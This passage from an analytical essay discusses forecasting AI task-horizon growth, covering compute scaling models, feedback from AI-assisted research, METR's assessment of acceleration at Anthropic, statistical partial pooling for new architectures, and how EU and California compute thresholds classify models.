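If the algorithms stay the same, the model predicts that plotting log horizon against log training compute will give a straight line with slope γ. Families of AI models with different algorithms should have parallel lines at different heights. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes built by nearly the same methods. They mostly inferred the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does.

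The researchers fitted 30 data points with one shared slope and a separate intercept for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6 per cent of the variation left after the intercepts (R² = 0.906), although the horizons levelled off somewhat at the largest sizes. One possible reason is that Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same text, which left the largest with too little text for its size. The researchers therefore used the scaling law for loss to calculate the compute that a model with the ideal balance of size and training text would have needed to match each model's loss. With these adjusted figures, R² rose to 0.949.

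Whitfill and colleagues do not regard the test as decisive, since it covers only two families and some levelling off remains. Both families are also transformers, so their shared slope is no evidence that System D, which has a new architecture and objective, would have the same slope.

More importantly, the test covers only the first equation. It doesn't show that algorithms improve faster when researchers have more experimental compute, which nearly half of the predicted growth depends on. If algorithms improved at their old pace regardless of compute, halving the growth of compute would cut the horizon's growth by only about a quarter. The historical record can't establish whether compute speeds up algorithmic progress, because any two quantities that grew steadily over the same years are proportional to each other, whether or not one causes the other.

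### Forecasts of a slowdown

To estimate dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030. In these projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI systems would then reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach it at 80 per cent reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies.

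The delay is longer at 80 per cent reliability because that horizon is always shorter than the 50 per cent one, so more of its growth to a given length happens after the slowdown begins. Diminishing returns to compute would also lengthen the delay. When the researchers fitted a curve that allows for them, R² rose to 0.972, and the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50 per cent reliability grew from two years to seven.

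These dates rest on an outdated starting point. A seven-month doubling time from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 would give a 40-hour horizon in late 2027, but GPT-6 Astra had reportedly reached about that length by November 2026. A slowdown in compute growth could still cause a long delay. But the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth has risen since the researchers estimated it, unless compute has also grown faster than before.

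### Errors per step

Why should horizons follow a power law in compute at all? Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, pass on a simple explanation. Like LeCun's argument about compounding errors, it assumes that a system gets each of n independent steps wrong with probability ε and can't recover, so that it completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to a required success rate q gives the longest task that it can do that reliably:

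n = log q / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log q / ε

When the error rate ε is small, the horizon is roughly proportional to its inverse. For a success rate of 50 per cent, an error rate of 1 per cent gives a horizon of 69 steps, 0.5 per cent gives 138, and 0.1 per cent gives 693. If each tenfold increase in compute divides the error rate by a fixed factor, it multiplies the horizon by roughly that factor, so exponential growth in compute produces exponential growth in horizons.

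A small change in one functional measure can be a large change in another. Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.5 per cent doubles the horizon. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use the same AI models. One checks the models' work every few hours and wants fewer errors within each interval, so further improvements soon make little difference to this engineer. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and can benefit from every improvement. A forecaster who uses a functional criterion could therefore find either a levelling off or steady growth in the same systems, depending on the measure.

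The explanation fits the shape of the trend better than its speed. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that if errors fall in step with pretraining loss, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. With the corrected scaling-law constants, it takes about 50 times as much. But with γ at 0.454, doubling the horizon takes only 2^(1/0.454), or about 4.6, times as much. So either the errors that ruin long tasks fall much faster than the loss, or the explanation leaves out something important, such as a system's ability to notice and correct its mistakes.

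The formula doesn't refer to attention or next-word prediction, so it would apply to System D if D also did long tasks in steps and could rarely recover from a mistake. But D's error rate could fall faster or more slowly with compute than a transformer's, and D's horizons would then follow a different trend.

### Data as a rival cause

Growth in training data could produce the same curve. Suppose that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that a system fails when it reaches one it hasn't learned to handle. Training on more varied examples leaves fewer such subtasks. Developers have increased the amount of training data roughly exponentially, which could have made horizons grow exponentially too.

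The data explanation is hard to separate from the compute explanation, because training on more text uses more compute. Their predictions differ when one input grows without the other. If data matters most, horizons could stop growing when developers run out of useful examples, even if they keep buying chips. Practice on programming problems, which a computer can generate and check, would also do little for tasks such as running a clinic. METR found much shorter horizons for using a computer by sight, as we would expect if data matters most.

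The Llama models provide a small test. Meta trained them on the same text, and the larger ones still had longer horizons, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. However, horizons levelled off at the largest sizes, as they would if data were short.

### A trend in a process

On either explanation, the trend is a feature of a development process whose inputs keep growing, and the systems are its successive products. Grouping systems by this process resembles grouping them by common descent, since developers build each generation with what they learned from the last. But descent alone doesn't keep a trend going, because a family of models can continue for years after its budget stops growing.

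The compute model suggests extending the old trend if developers replace the transformer in 2028 but their compute keeps quadrupling every year. It treats a new architecture as one more improvement in algorithms, which raises A as earlier improvements did. The model suggests discarding the trend if developers keep the transformer but their compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, because the horizon's doubling time would then lengthen to 27 months. A forecaster who groups systems by architecture would make the opposite choice in each case. The price of computation is a precedent for extending a trend across a change in design, since its long fall continued through several changes of hardware.

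The model can treat a new architecture this way only if a single multiplier captures its advantage. No single multiplier captures the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, because that advantage grew with scale. A new design with a better scaling exponent would steepen the horizon trend even if compute grew no faster, and one with a worse exponent would flatten it. So structure still matters on the process reading, but mainly because it affects how efficiently a system turns compute into ability.

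A developer can also change the process without changing the architecture. Epoch AI lists extra compute for running finished models among the changes for 2024. Whitfill and colleagues' equations do not include this compute, since they count only compute for training and experiments.

### AI systems as research labour

Slower compute growth would change the amount of one input, but AI systems that do AI research would change the process itself. In the compute model, the inputs affect the horizon but not the reverse. If systems with longer horizons do more of the research, the horizon of current systems becomes an input to the development of later ones.

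The version of the model that includes labour can show what this would do. With the researchers' estimates, it reads

growth of Y = 0.60 × growth of compute + 0.29 × growth of labour

Now suppose that each doubling of the horizon multiplies the effective amount of research labour by 2^k, on top of any hiring. The growth of labour then includes k × growth of Y, and collecting the terms in Y gives

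growth of Y = (growth without feedback) / (1 − 0.29k)

Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this case, and the numbers below depend on their rough estimates for OpenAI, so they are only an illustration.

| k | Effect of one doubling of the horizon on research labour | Horizon growth compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 time |
| 1 | Doubles it | 1.4 times |
| 2 | Quadruples it | 2.4 times |
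| 3.5 | Multiplies it by about 11 | No steady rate: growth keeps accelerating |

Weak feedback makes the line steeper but leaves it straight. Once 0.29k reaches 1, a straight line no longer fits. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule that acceleration depends on the product of the effects around each feedback loop. They roughly calculated in September 2026 that the loops were too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but were apparently getting stronger.

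*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why a forecaster can't find the threshold from a chart of capabilities. Its model compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. A developer can cross the threshold before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be fast for other reasons while the feedback remains weak. A forecaster therefore needs measurements of the research itself, such as how much an improvement in one model helps to build the next and how long each development cycle takes.

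### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about this feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Over 11 weeks, METR studied internal data on Anthropic's research, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, puts the rates at about 15 points a year before that date and 29 after it. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised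 by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, and it attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Most of this help goes to human researchers, who still direct the work. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same factor. In a July note, METR (2026) explains that this is because research also needs compute, and guesses that overall progress would double when individual researchers are about 3.5 times as productive.

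If METR is right, its finding counts against the assumption that labour is not the bottleneck. In the simplest version of the compute model, the rate of capability growth can't double unless the rate of compute growth does. The conflict is somewhat indirect, because the model also counts experimental compute and predicts task horizons, while METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute and measured an index of benchmark scores. Still, a forecaster who tracked only the compute budget would probably have missed the acceleration.

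There are several reasons to be cautious about its size. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the contrast. When METR added other companies' models to the trend, the estimate fell to 1.4. That figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was catching up with its competitors, or too low if the competitors' earlier models were better tuned to these benchmarks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports disagreement within METR's team.

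The cause is uncertain too. Part of the rise came with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in early 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a statement that the advances behind that jump came without significant help from the AI models of the time, and suggests that more training compute may also have contributed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. He argues that this explanation no longer fits once the unreleased models are included, because they continue to improve faster than the old rate.

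Progress could be faster than before without continuing to accelerate. Globaia reports that if the current pace holds, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, a model by the AI Futures Project gives four to five years instead. METR's data fit both possibilities. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and has little confidence in the conclusion.

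Neither a structural nor a functional criterion would have helped a forecaster anticipate the change. Anthropic's newer models may well be transformers built much like the older ones, and they can take the same tests. A forecaster using either criterion could therefore have grouped them with the older models and extended the old trend line.

### The extrapolator's circle

A forecaster who relies on a cause has to know that it will still operate in the new case. Daniel Steel, a philosopher who has written about extrapolation in biology and the social sciences, discusses the difficulty of knowing this as the extrapolator's circle. Suppose a substance causes cancer in rats and a toxicologist wants to know whether it causes cancer in people too. Rats are a good guide if the substance works by the same mechanism in both species. But to establish this, the toxicologist has to know how the substance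 works in people, and someone who fully understood that would not need evidence from rats.

Steel's solution is to compare only the stages of the mechanism where the two cases are likely to differ. Late stages are especially useful, because an earlier difference that matters should show up there. For example, aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. Researchers can compare how the liver breaks it down in rats, mice and people, and how much it damages DNA, without waiting to see who develops cancer. On this evidence, people are more like rats.

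A future AI system has no late stages to examine. The three ways of classifying it become circular at different points.

A forecaster who uses a structural criterion can sometimes learn the design in advance, at least inside the company building the system. But the design is an early stage, and the forecaster still has to know that it will turn compute into ability as past designs did. Training small versions comes closest to Steel's comparison, because it can reveal a new design's scaling exponent before anyone builds the full system. But small runs can mislead, as they did when developers followed the older rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text.

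The functional criterion has the opposite problem. It tests task horizon, the last stage, but nobody can run the test until the system is finished. Even then, we can't infer from a shared horizon that the same cause will drive its successors' progress.

The process reading allows earlier checks, since companies order chips and build data centres years before they train a system on them. An outsider can follow these investments without knowing anything about the system's architecture. But the forecaster has to assume that a given increase in compute will improve capability as much as it did before, and METR's findings suggest that this relation can change within a year. People inside a company can watch for such a change by comparing successive models with the compute and labour that went into them, but outsiders mostly can't. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR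 found most informative.

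## How should a forecast treat a capable system of new structure?

When System D appears, with a new architecture and training objective but a task horizon on the trend line, outsiders will have to predict how its successors will do. They mostly can't tell in advance whether the causes of the old trend will also drive progress in a new kind of system. Partial pooling, a standard statistical method, lets them use the transformers' record without assuming that D's family will improve at exactly the old rate. A strict structural forecaster would instead discard that record, and a strict functional one would extend the old line unchanged.

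### Partial pooling

The forecaster first gives each structural class its own trend line. For a system in class j released at time t,

log₂ h = aⱼ + bⱼ × t + e

Here h is the system's horizon, aⱼ is the level of its class, bⱼ is the growth rate of the class in doublings a year, and e is the amount by which this one system misses the line. The forecaster then treats the classes themselves as a sample from a wider population:

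aⱼ ~ Normal(α, ω²)  
bⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The sign ~ means "is drawn from". Across classes, growth rates have average μ and standard deviation τ, which measures how much they typically differ. The levels have average α and spread ω.

The value of τ determines how much the old record informs a forecast for D's family. If τ is zero, every class grows at the same rate, so the old slope applies to D's family, as under a functional criterion. If τ is very large, the transformers' growth rate provides almost no information about that of D's family, as under a structural criterion. The two criteria are the extreme settings of one model, and a forecaster can choose a value of τ in between.

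Function also helps decide which classes belong in the population. The record consists of designs that led the field, because nobody fits a frontier trend to designs that companies abandoned early. D qualifies because of its measured horizon. If horizons measured on METR's tasks are off by the same factor for every D-like system, the error changes only the level of D's class.

### An illustrative example

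Suppose there have been two structural classes, and that their horizons grew by 1.7 and 3 doublings a year. These rates correspond to doubling every seven months and every four months. Assume that we know both exactly. Their mean is 2.35 and their standard deviation is

s = √[((1.7 − 2.35)² + (3 − 2.35)²) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 0.92

A forecast for a third class is less certain than this, because the third class may differ from the average and because the average of two classes may be a poor estimate of μ. With J past classes, the predictive standard deviation is

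s × √(1 + 1/J) = 0.92 × √1.5 ≈ 1.1

The standard deviation, s, is estimated from only two numbers, so going two standard deviations either side of the mean, which gives about 0.1 to 4.6 doublings a year, understates the uncertainty. The usual correction, which uses Student's t distribution, raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 12.7, and the 95 per cent interval then extends about 14 doublings a year either side of the mean. At the bottom of this interval the horizon halves every month, and at the top it grows about 100,000-fold in a year.

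Nobody believes that both extremes are live possibilities, but the two growth rates don't rule them out. The forecaster has to rule them out with a prior judgement about how much classes differ:

| Assumed τ | Predictive standard deviation | 95% interval, in doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 to 3.6 |
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.1 to 4.8 |
| 2 | 2.4 | −2.5 to 7.2 |

The data exclude very small values of τ but hardly limit it from above. If τ were 0.1, a gap of 1.3 between two classes would be about nine times the standard deviation of such gaps. Someone who agrees with Ned Block that few designs can perform a demanding function would choose a low value, and someone who shares Jaegwon Kim's doubts about mixed classes would choose a high one. These two people could agree on every measurement and still give very different forecasts for D.

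Data on more classes would help more than further tests of the classes already recorded, as with Block's sleeping drugs. If s stayed at 0.92, the interval calculated without prior judgement would shrink from 14 doublings on either side with two classes to 4.6 with three and 2.8 with five.

The method treats D's family as another random draw from the same population, a weakness that more calculation can't fix. Developers built reasoning models out of ordinary language models, so the first two classes are closely related. D may be further from both than they are from each other, in which case the gap between them understates τ. The forecaster also decides how finely to divide the record, and counting every generation as a class would produce many classes that differ little.

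### Measuring the new class

D's first measured horizon roughly fixes the level of its class, but the forecaster also needs a successor's horizon to estimate the growth rate.

Suppose that τ is 1, and that each measured horizon misses its class's line by a standard deviation of half a doubling. If D's successor comes out six months later with a horizon four times as long, the measured growth rate is 4 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of √2 × 0.5/0.5, or about 1.4. The forecaster combines this with the inherited rate and gives more weight to whichever has the smaller variance:

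(2.35/1.5 + 4/2) / (1/1.5 + 1/2) ≈ 3.1

The variance is 1.5 (1.22²) for the inherited rate and 2 (1.41²) for the measured rate. The table shows what happens if later systems keep the same pace.

| Systems measured in D's class | Forecast growth rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None, or D alone | 2.35 | −0.1 to 4.8 |
| Two, six months apart | 3.1 | 1.2 to 4.9 |
| Three, over one year | 3.6 | 2.4 to 4.8 |
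| Five, over one year | 3.7 | 2.6 to 4.8 |

The forecast moves a little less than halfway from the old average to the measured rate after two systems, and about four fifths of the way after five, by which point the choice of τ hardly matters. A separate trend for reasoning models likewise became useful only once several of them had scores.

Data can also make a forecaster less certain. If D's class turned out to grow by 7 doublings a year, the standard deviation across the three classes would be 2.8, and the predictive standard deviation for a fourth class would rise from 1.1 to 3.2. The AI Futures Project, asked by a reader whether another year of data should narrow its forecasts, replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily go up.

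### How forecasters handle a change of method

The AI Futures Project maintains one of the most detailed public models of AI progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the August 2026 version, which predicts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The model counts a new architecture as a gain in effective compute, as Whitfill and colleagues' model does, and does not divide systems into structural classes.

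The original version used METR's task horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The team now considers this a weak method, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. It has added two other measures, the leading AI company's revenue and "uplift" (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work).

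A simplified version of the uplift method starts from Daniel Kokotajlo's central guesses that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff pointed to a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would make the date half a year earlier.

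Each forecaster weights the three methods and combines the results. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same answer. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because all three methods rely on the same projected growth in effective compute, and an error in that projection would shift all three results together. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that treating training compute as the single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

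The forecasters adjust the model's output by hand to allow for what it leaves out. Eli Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes. He did the same with an earlier model, moving its prediction of a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and he still thinks 2030 was the better estimate. Brendan Halstead found the model's 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 too confident and lowered it to 60 per cent. These adjustments have some of the same effect as a larger τ, but they also have to cover coding errors, data shortages and everything else the model omits, so a reader can't tell how much of the extra uncertainty is about new methods.

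The model then failed an early test. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's November assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then at less than 4 per cent. The team kept the model and all its assumptions but discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

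Filtering is a legitimate way to learn from a surprise, and partial pooling uses new measurements in a similar way. But filtering only selects among simulations the model can produce. If fewer than 4 per cent of them survive, the new forecast comes from the part of the model where its assumptions are least tested. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons the model was wrong but reached no firm conclusion. If the reason is that progress no longer depends on effective compute as it used to, the surviving simulations contain the same mistake.

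Other forecasters limit how far they extrapolate the trend. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, written by someone who works on METR's tasks, projects a time horizon of one working month by the end of 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, and by the end of 2029 if it doubles every seven. The post advises against extrapolating much further, because AI systems will by then be automating much of AI research, and shortages may slow the growth of compute around 2030. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives the same two reasons for distrusting a four-year extrapolation.

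Both discount the trend because they expect the development process to change. Neither gives a new architecture as a reason, although automated researchers might well invent one. Stopping at one month avoids false precision about what comes next, but someone who has to plan for 2031 still needs a forecast for that year, even if its interval is wide.

### The EU's threshold

Regulators face a similar problem, but they must give a yes-or-no answer rather than an interval, because a developer needs to know whether a rule covers its new model.

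The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", such as testing for dangers, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. The legal test is functional, since a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. But regulators presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, this rule still applied after the amendments of 27 July 2026.

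The usual estimate for the number of operations needed to train a transformer is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. By this estimate, training Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, which is below the threshold, so its developer would have had no presumption to rebut. A version with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training text would take about 5.9 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold.

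That formula suits only some transformers, but a developer can also count the hardware. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the second method multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their top speed and the share of it they achieve. Suppose D's developer plans to use 10,000 chips for 60 days, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and expects to achieve 40 per cent of it. Then

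10,000 × 5,184,000 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵

and D is above the line, whatever its architecture. The EU's rule is structural only in that it depends on the compute regime, and it uses only the amount of compute.

### Rebuttal and designation

A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. This can happen before training starts, so there may be no test results yet. The Commission therefore accepts forecast benchmark scores, for example from scaling analyses, and strongly advises developers to add details such as the architecture and training techniques.

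So a developer, like a forecaster, may have to predict a new system's abilities from its design. This is easier for System A, whose predecessors provide a scaling curve, than for System D, whose design has no track record. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case. The Commission does not accept the argument that a model is harmless because its developer has installed safeguards.

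The Commission also expects the level of ability needed to count among "the most advanced models" to rise. A developer whose model crosses 10²⁵ operations in 2028 may therefore find the presumption easier to rebut than one whose model crossed it in 2025.

Conversely, the Commission can designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The annex listing what it must consider, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the training compute and the kinds of input and output. This route exists to catch models that the compute threshold misses, but its criteria still start with facts about how developers built the model.

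The two corrections don't work equally well. Developers have a strong reason to contest a presumption that is wrong about their model. But if D is efficient enough to stay below the threshold, its developer doesn't have to notify anyone unless the Commission adopts further criteria, so officials have to discover its abilities themselves.

### When does a modified model count as new?

The Commission has also had to decide when one model becomes another. Under its guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pretraining run, and everything the same developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same model's life.

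A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. The Commission regards that company as the provider of a new model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original used 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. A company that uses 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations for further training therefore becomes the provider of a new model, but if the original developer had done the same training, the result would still count as the old model.

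This makes sense for deciding who is responsible, but it is a poor guide for a forecaster. A reinforcement learning run could greatly lengthen a model's task horizon using a twentieth of the original compute. That run would fall below the one-third indicator, although it might meet the Commission's broader test about capabilities. The Commission calls the rule forward-looking and acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold.

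Regulators also consider which model a new one was derived from. If a company becomes the provider of a modified model in this way, and the original carried systemic risk, they presume that the new model also has high-impact capabilities. But a developer who trains a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation, doesn't have to count the compute that went into the large one.

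| Compute that counts towards the threshold | Compute that need not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and later updates to the weights | Testing the finished model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| Training existing weights that the developer builds into the model | Training the parent model used in distillation |
| | Experiments that only teach the researchers something |

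A distilled model may therefore have many of its parent's abilities and mistakes, even though very little compute is counted for it. Excluding the parent's compute keeps the calculation manageable, since outsiders often couldn't estimate that figure, but the threshold then doesn't account for the similarities we would expect from common descent.

Adding a new scaffold doesn't count as training. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of the trained weights and architecture, and that everything around them belongs to the system. The paper finds that official definitions leave this boundary unclear, so companies can dispute whether a modification changed the model or only the system around it. The boundary matters to a forecaster because METR measures a model and a scaffold together, while the compute threshold applies only to the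 model.

### Is compute a good proxy?

The main advantage of compute is that developers know it in advance, and the European Commission asks only for an estimate accurate to within 30 per cent. Capabilities are harder to specify. The Commission considered it unfeasible to list everything a general-purpose model must be able to do, so it uses compute in that definition too. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

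Function overrides this rule in exceptional cases. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. A system like LeCun's proposed world models might need the opposite exception. If it controlled robots and produced no language, it would fail the normal test however much compute it used, and someone would have to show that it was general enough to count as general-purpose.

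The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy. The official explanation of the threshold, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes it as one of several relevant approximations of capability, given the state of the art when the Act took effect. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) reports the objection that more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning undermine such thresholds, and describes the Commission as under-resourced.

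The objection from reasoning models is sound but limited. Reinforcement learning updates the weights, so its compute counts towards the training total. The compute a finished model uses to reason about each question does not count, because it isn't training. Two models with equal training compute can therefore have very different abilities if only one was trained to write out long reasoning, or if users let one reason for longer.

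More efficient training is a bigger problem, because it makes a fixed threshold wrong in both directions. Suppose better algorithms let developers get the same result with a third of the compute each year. After two years, a model could match an older 10²⁵ model with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations and escape the presumption. Meanwhile, companies keep spending more, so the threshold also captures models that are no longer among the most advanced. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission can change the number without a new Act of the EU's parliament and governments. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026)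 reported that a review of the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, but work on the criteria for systemic risk was not.

California set a higher threshold than the EU. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The enlarged Chinchilla, at 5.9 × 10²⁵ operations, would face the EU's presumption but fall outside California's law. Unlike the EU's rules, California's definition doesn't let a developer exempt a model by showing that it is weak, or let officials add a model that was trained with less compute but turns out to be strong.

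A compute threshold can work well as a first filter while most leading models turn compute into ability in the same way, since any model above the threshold is then probably worth a closer look. A new structure could change that relation before anyone revised the threshold. If D reached a ten-hour horizon with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, neither threshold would apply to it, and European regulators would have to rely on test results to bring it under the rules.
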